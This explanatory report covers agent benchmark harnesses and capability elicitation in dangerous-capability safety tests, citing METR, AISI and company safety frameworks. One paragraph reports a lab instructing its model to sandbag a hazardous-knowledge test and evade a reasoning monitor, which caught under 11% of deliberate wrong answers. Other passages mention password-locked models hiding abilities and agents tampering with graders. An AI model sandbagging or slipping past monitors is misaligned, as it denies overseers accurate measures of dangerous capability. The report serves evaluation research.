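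The split also depends on which harness the full one is compared with. If the baseline is a fairly good harness, with which the weak model already scores 45 and the strong model 64, the full harness's average contribution falls from 22.5 to 3, even though the full harness hasn't changed.

### A harness that does the whole job

In an extreme case, the harness leaves nothing for the model to do differently. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to collect records from an imitation trade database that sometimes returns errors and duplicates. The agent should fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the rest.

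The standard harness did all of that itself and left the model only a few blanks to fill in. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

The marking was also faulty. It checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, but not whether the records were correct, so a set of invented records got the same mark as the correct ones.

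Zhang, Motaali and colleagues therefore changed the harness and the marking separately, on a task with duplicate records. In the new harness, the model made all the decisions. The new marking compared the submission with the true records, where 1 means a perfect match. These are four of the seven models they tested:

| Model | Old harness, old marking | Old harness, new marking | New harness, old marking | New harness, new marking |
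|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

All seven models submitted the same data with the old harness, so better marking couldn't have given them different scores. Scores did differ when the new harness was used with the old marking, but they were misleading, since Llama got more than half the marks even though all its records were wrong.

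They conclude that a score measures a model's ability only if the model makes every decision the benchmark is supposed to test. Otherwise, the evaluator should either let the model make those decisions or report the result as a score for the whole system.

However, handing decisions back to the model can create new obstacles. In the new harness, the model has to write out all the cleaned records again to submit them. On a wider set of these tasks, Llama scored zero because it submitted nothing, although it had fetched most of the records when the harness wrote them out. The zero reflects its inability to submit the records and is weak evidence of how well it handled errors.

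### Proposals for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on disclosure, want every agent score to come with a "harness card". The card would list the tools, the time and step limits, what happens to old text, when the harness retries, how it checks the model's work, what it records and what the agent is allowed to do.

For Kimi K3's 97.5% in the comparison of three harnesses, part of such a card might look like this:

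| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 |
| Tools | One command line, 30 seconds per command |
| Context window | 1 million tokens |
| Time | 50 minutes per task |
| Network | Connection to the model only |
| Marking | In the container the agent had used |

The last line would concern a careful reader because Dan and colleagues warn that an agent can tamper with the software around the code it is repairing. For their main results, they graded each repair in a fresh copy of the system. The version number also matters because popular harnesses receive more than two updates a day, according to a finding cited by Liu and Han.

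A card describes the harness but not how much it changed the score. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose running at least two models in at least two harnesses and publishing all four scores, along with any changes in the ranking. Those scores would show whether the same help adds 40 points to one model's score and 5 to another's. Liu and Han would add an unchanged rerun to show how much of a difference might be due to chance. Rerunning every combination means eight full runs instead of one, which is expensive for long tasks.

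A cheaper option is to test every model in the same harness, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does for many of its comparisons. But, as with the Pokémon games, one harness may not suit every model equally. On a benchmark of website tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models in another. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tried three small models in six coding harnesses, concludes that an evaluator has to test the combination of model and harness that people will use.

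A company could also try 20 harnesses, publish the best score and fully describe the harness that produced it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. The company could at least state in its card how many harnesses it tried and whether it chose among them using the same tasks that produced the published score.

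## Safety tests that try to draw out a model's best performance

A company that wants a high score on a coding benchmark has good reason to try many harnesses. When it tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, a low score is more convenient, because the company may have to add safeguards or delay the release if the score is high. An evaluator can also easily get a low score by accident, for instance by leaving out a tool or letting the model refuse.

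These tests are meant to find out what a determined user could get from the model, so the evaluator deliberately helps it. A success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.

### From a first attempt to a final run

Suppose one of the tasks is to set up a web server on an unfamiliar machine, and the model writes instructions for a human instead of doing the work. An evaluator looking for its best performance might then take these steps:

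1. Fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, so that it follows instructions and carries out tasks itself.
2. Give it tools, such as a command line and a way to manage long tasks.
3. Improve the prompt and perhaps add worked examples.
4. Allow more attempts.
5. Run it on a set of development tasks, read the records of the failures, fix what can be fixed and repeat.
6. Run the finished setup on held-out tasks and report that score.

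A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Whether allowing 20 attempts is a fair test depends on the danger. An attacker can run 20 programs and see which one works, but can't easily try 20 laboratory procedures that take a month each. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, therefore recommends allowing many attempts where the threat involves them.

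The fifth step requires the most judgement. METR (2024) published guidelines for it that sort failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes it even during the final run, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, then accepts any that remain |
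| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of text | Chooses either treatment |

When a model fails because it lacks a fact, the failure is spurious only if the evaluator could supply the fact by adding the same text to every task's prompt, as with today's date or an explanation of the tools. If the fact matters to just one task, the failure is real, and the evaluator may not supply the fact as a hint. Much the same distinction separates a reusable harness from AISLE's hints about a known software flaw.

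METR's rules also guard against evaluators who want a low score. If excluding or rerunning faulty runs makes the total significantly lower, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. Evaluators can't dismiss a high score as memorised just because the model did worse on similar tasks. At the end, they must declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any margin they added for later improvement is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score.

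METR also warns that evaluators can overestimate a model's abilities if they wrongly classify real failures as spurious. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AISI's researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot study and make sure that test material hasn't leaked into the material they use for elicitation. They also report methods that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

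AISI also considers whose effort the test should imitate, which METR's categories leave out. Attackers differ in their prompting skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A harness with many copies of a model may be realistic for a government but not for someone working alone.

### How much elicitation has added

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the size of such gains from other researchers' results. They asked how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement without the help. If a calculator lets a model perform as well as one trained with five times the computing power but no calculator, the calculator's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

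Toolformer, for example, is a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and then beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so on those benchmarks, learning to use tools was equivalent to increasing the small model's training compute more than 20-fold. The extra training used only about 0.1% as much computing power as the model's original training.

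| Help | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others |
| An instruction to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, nothing on many other language benchmarks |

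Most of the methods had a gain above 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in the individual estimates, though they thought the overall picture was informative. The last row shows how the unit can mislead. Fine-tuning mostly changed how the model responded to requests, and didn't make it as good overall as a model trained with 3,900 times the computing power.

These figures also come from older models. Current models routinely reason step by step and use tools, so an evaluator in 2026 already has much of that gain at the start. AISI's protocol describes elicitation as comparable to 5 to 20 times more training compute, but this is probably a restatement of Davidson and colleagues' finding rather than a new measurement.

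More recent results vary widely. METR found no clear advantage in the companies' own harnesses, whereas better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the remaining gain will be either small or large.

Sometimes the evaluator only has to deal with refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives two scores for each of several biology tests. One counts refusals, including cautious replies that don't fully answer, as failures, and the other counts them as successes. OpenAI uses a level of expert performance as its warning threshold.

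| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

The last test is the only one where how refusals are handled determines whether Astra passes the threshold. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so comparing unadjusted scores could make a better model look less capable.

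### The effort and margin that companies report

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for handling dangerous AI abilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A policy typically names a level of ability at which the company must act. After the test, users may find better ways to use the model, so the company needs to act before the model's measured score reaches that level.

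For example, suppose the dangerous level corresponds to 80% on some test, and the company expects that new harnesses could add 15 points before it next tests the model. It should then raise the alarm when the model scores 65%. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a "safety buffer" in 2023.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tries to test its models with suitable harnesses and extra computing power. It also sets "alert thresholds" meant to go off before a model could reach a critical level between full assessments. If progress is faster than expected, Google can test more often or move the thresholds. But the framework's description of this process gives no figure for the buffer between an alert threshold and a critical level, so an outsider can't judge whether the buffer is large enough.

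Google also acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than it does. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder, so its own experience of using the model is useful evidence. This reasoning is sensible, but it wouldn't help much with an ability that nobody at Google uses in their job.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". For the Astra report, OpenAI tried various prompts and harnesses, but it calls the results only "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could reveal more, and it doesn't estimate how much more.

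OpenAI has sometimes left a margin for what better elicitation might find by acting early. It applied its stricter biology safeguards to GPT-5 although it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic's phrase "wider safety margin" refers instead to how many borderline requests the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 block.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging, though the experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to. OpenAI's framework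 calls for elicitation that overcomes the problem or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the true score.

Nobody knows the true ability of an ordinary model, so some researchers train models to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password, then check whether elicitation finds it. *The Elicitation Game* uses this method.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score, the training may have drawn out an ability the model already had, or it may have taught the model the task.

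Worked examples raise the same doubt. Suppose a test asks a model to identify the broken part in a coffee machine from a description of the fault. One solved example shows the answer format, the name of a single part, but fifty examples covering most possible faults would amount to a repair manual. Somewhere between the two, the evaluator stops explaining the task and starts supplying the knowledge the test was supposed to measure.

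A final run on held-out tasks doesn't settle this. If the model does well on faults that weren't among the examples, it didn't simply copy an answer, but good examples may still have taught it a general method.

A better clue is how often the model succeeded before the training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks by the probability that a model solves them into those that are practically impossible for it, those it solves reliably, and an unstable region in between. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 1% to 90% on a task with a definite answer that is hard to guess. The ability was already within reach, because 100 attempts before training would have produced at least one success about 63% of the time. If the original rate was one in a billion, all 100 attempts would almost certainly have failed, and the training must have contributed much more.

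This clue has limits. A model that always refuses also has a success rate of zero, so the evaluator has to deal with refusals first. On a multiple-choice test with four options, even a model that knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing.

Evaluators can also train a second copy of the model on the same questions with the answers scrambled, as Yun and colleagues did with their word puzzles. If the scrambled answers help as much as the correct ones, the correct answers probably didn't teach the model the subject.

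For a safety test, it may matter less than it seems whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. If anybody can download a model and fine-tune it for a few hundred dollars with public data, the danger is the same either way. METR accordingly asks what abilities are accessible with a plausible amount of further work. But the evaluator should still ask where the training data came from. If only a handful of specialists could have written it, the result shows what those specialists, who need the model's help least, could do with it.

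### What it means to say that a model can do something

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have tried to define what evaluators are looking for. They start from a view that seems implicit in most testing, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions, including the prompt, the settings and all the software around the model.

This explains why failure on one bad prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, but it also counts correct answers that don't demonstrate the capability. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has only repeated a number. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers can similarly score well without solving the problems.

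Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which the following is reliably true: if it tries to do the task, it succeeds. They don't mean that a model has intentions. It "tries" to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, and they suggest a test for this:

- A change that matters should change the answer. If 23 becomes 24, the answer should no longer be 57.
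- A change that doesn't matter should leave the answer alone. Writing "plus" instead of the symbol should make no difference.

The model that was told to say 57 fails the first part. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test, then calculates how often the rest are right under each of several sets of conditions. A wrong sum counts as a failure if the model tried, but a refusal doesn't, because the model hasn't been tested.

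Astra's results on practical laboratory knowledge show the effect. A score of 63.3% on the 60 questions corresponds to 38 correct answers. Counting refusals as successes raises the total to 54, so there were 16 refusals and six wrong answers. If only the refusals should be discarded, 38 of the remaining 44 answers are correct, or 86%.

That figure assumes Astra would have done equally well on the 16 questions it refused. It presumably refused the ones that looked most dangerous, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. Harding and Sharadin themselves advise caution when a model tries to answer only a narrow range of questions.

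In their account, worked examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while an instruction to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes whether it tries, so the ability remains. They treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability.

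Philosophers have a standard objection to definitions of this kind. If refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would seem odd to say that it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem and suggest fixing it by requiring that there be something the model might actually do that would lead to success.

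For evaluators, a more serious objection is that the definition puts no limit on the conditions. If the prompt contains the whole repair manual, the model may look up the fault and name the right part. It passes the test for trying because its answer changes with the fault and not with the wording, and it succeeds reliably. The definition therefore implies that the model could diagnose coffee machines before anyone gave it the manual. Although the requirement to try rules out prompts that contain the answer, it still allows a prompt like this one, which supplies the method.

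Harding and Sharadin have a partial reply. They distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular setting, where the evaluator first fixes which conditions can vary. If customers can change only the prompt and don't have the manual, the manual doesn't belong in the test. This works well, but the evaluator must decide whose situation the score describes before deciding how much help to give the model.

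### Three claims from one set of results

A safety score could support a claim about the model by itself, about a product that contains it, or about what an expert could get from it. The same 60 questions need a different amount of help for each:

| Claim | Help that belongs in the test | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does unaided | None beyond the question, and a refusal is a failure | 63.3% |
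| What a product does | The product's own tools, instructions and safeguards | Neither published score measures this |
| What an expert could get from it | Anything an expert could add without knowing the answer, including ways round refusals | Up to 90.0% if only the refusals change |

Even the unaided score includes some help, because each question comes with four possible answers. The GPT-4 diagnoses described earlier show how much such help can matter.

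A product may score higher or lower than the model inside it. A search tool might raise Astra's score, though OpenAI and its partners never published these questions and wrote some of them to be obscure to outsiders. Filters that block dangerous requests would lower it. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable has safeguards that stop it from doing high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to trusted partners. A low biology score for Fable would be accurate for its customers but quite wrong as a measure of what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model.

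Only the third claim matters for OpenAI's threshold of 80%, or 48 correct answers. If an expert got Astra to answer all 16 of the refused questions, Astra would need to get ten of them right to reach the threshold. It would get about four right by guessing randomly, and about 14 at its success rate on the questions it did answer. So Astra would probably reach the threshold, and OpenAI was right to compare the threshold with the adjusted score.

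An expert could still get more than 90%. That figure is the limit only for eliminating refusals, and better elicitation might also correct some of the six wrong answers. An expert could break a question into parts, notice a bad answer and ask again. The participants in the Oxford study got much less out of their chatbots than the models produced alone, but they had no medical training.

If an expert took part, some of the correct answers would be theirs. OpenAI's threshold is the score a group of experts got when their most common answer to each question was counted, so an expert who scored 90% with Astra might have got many of those answers right without the model. To measure what Astra adds, an evaluator would have to give the same questions to experts with and without it.
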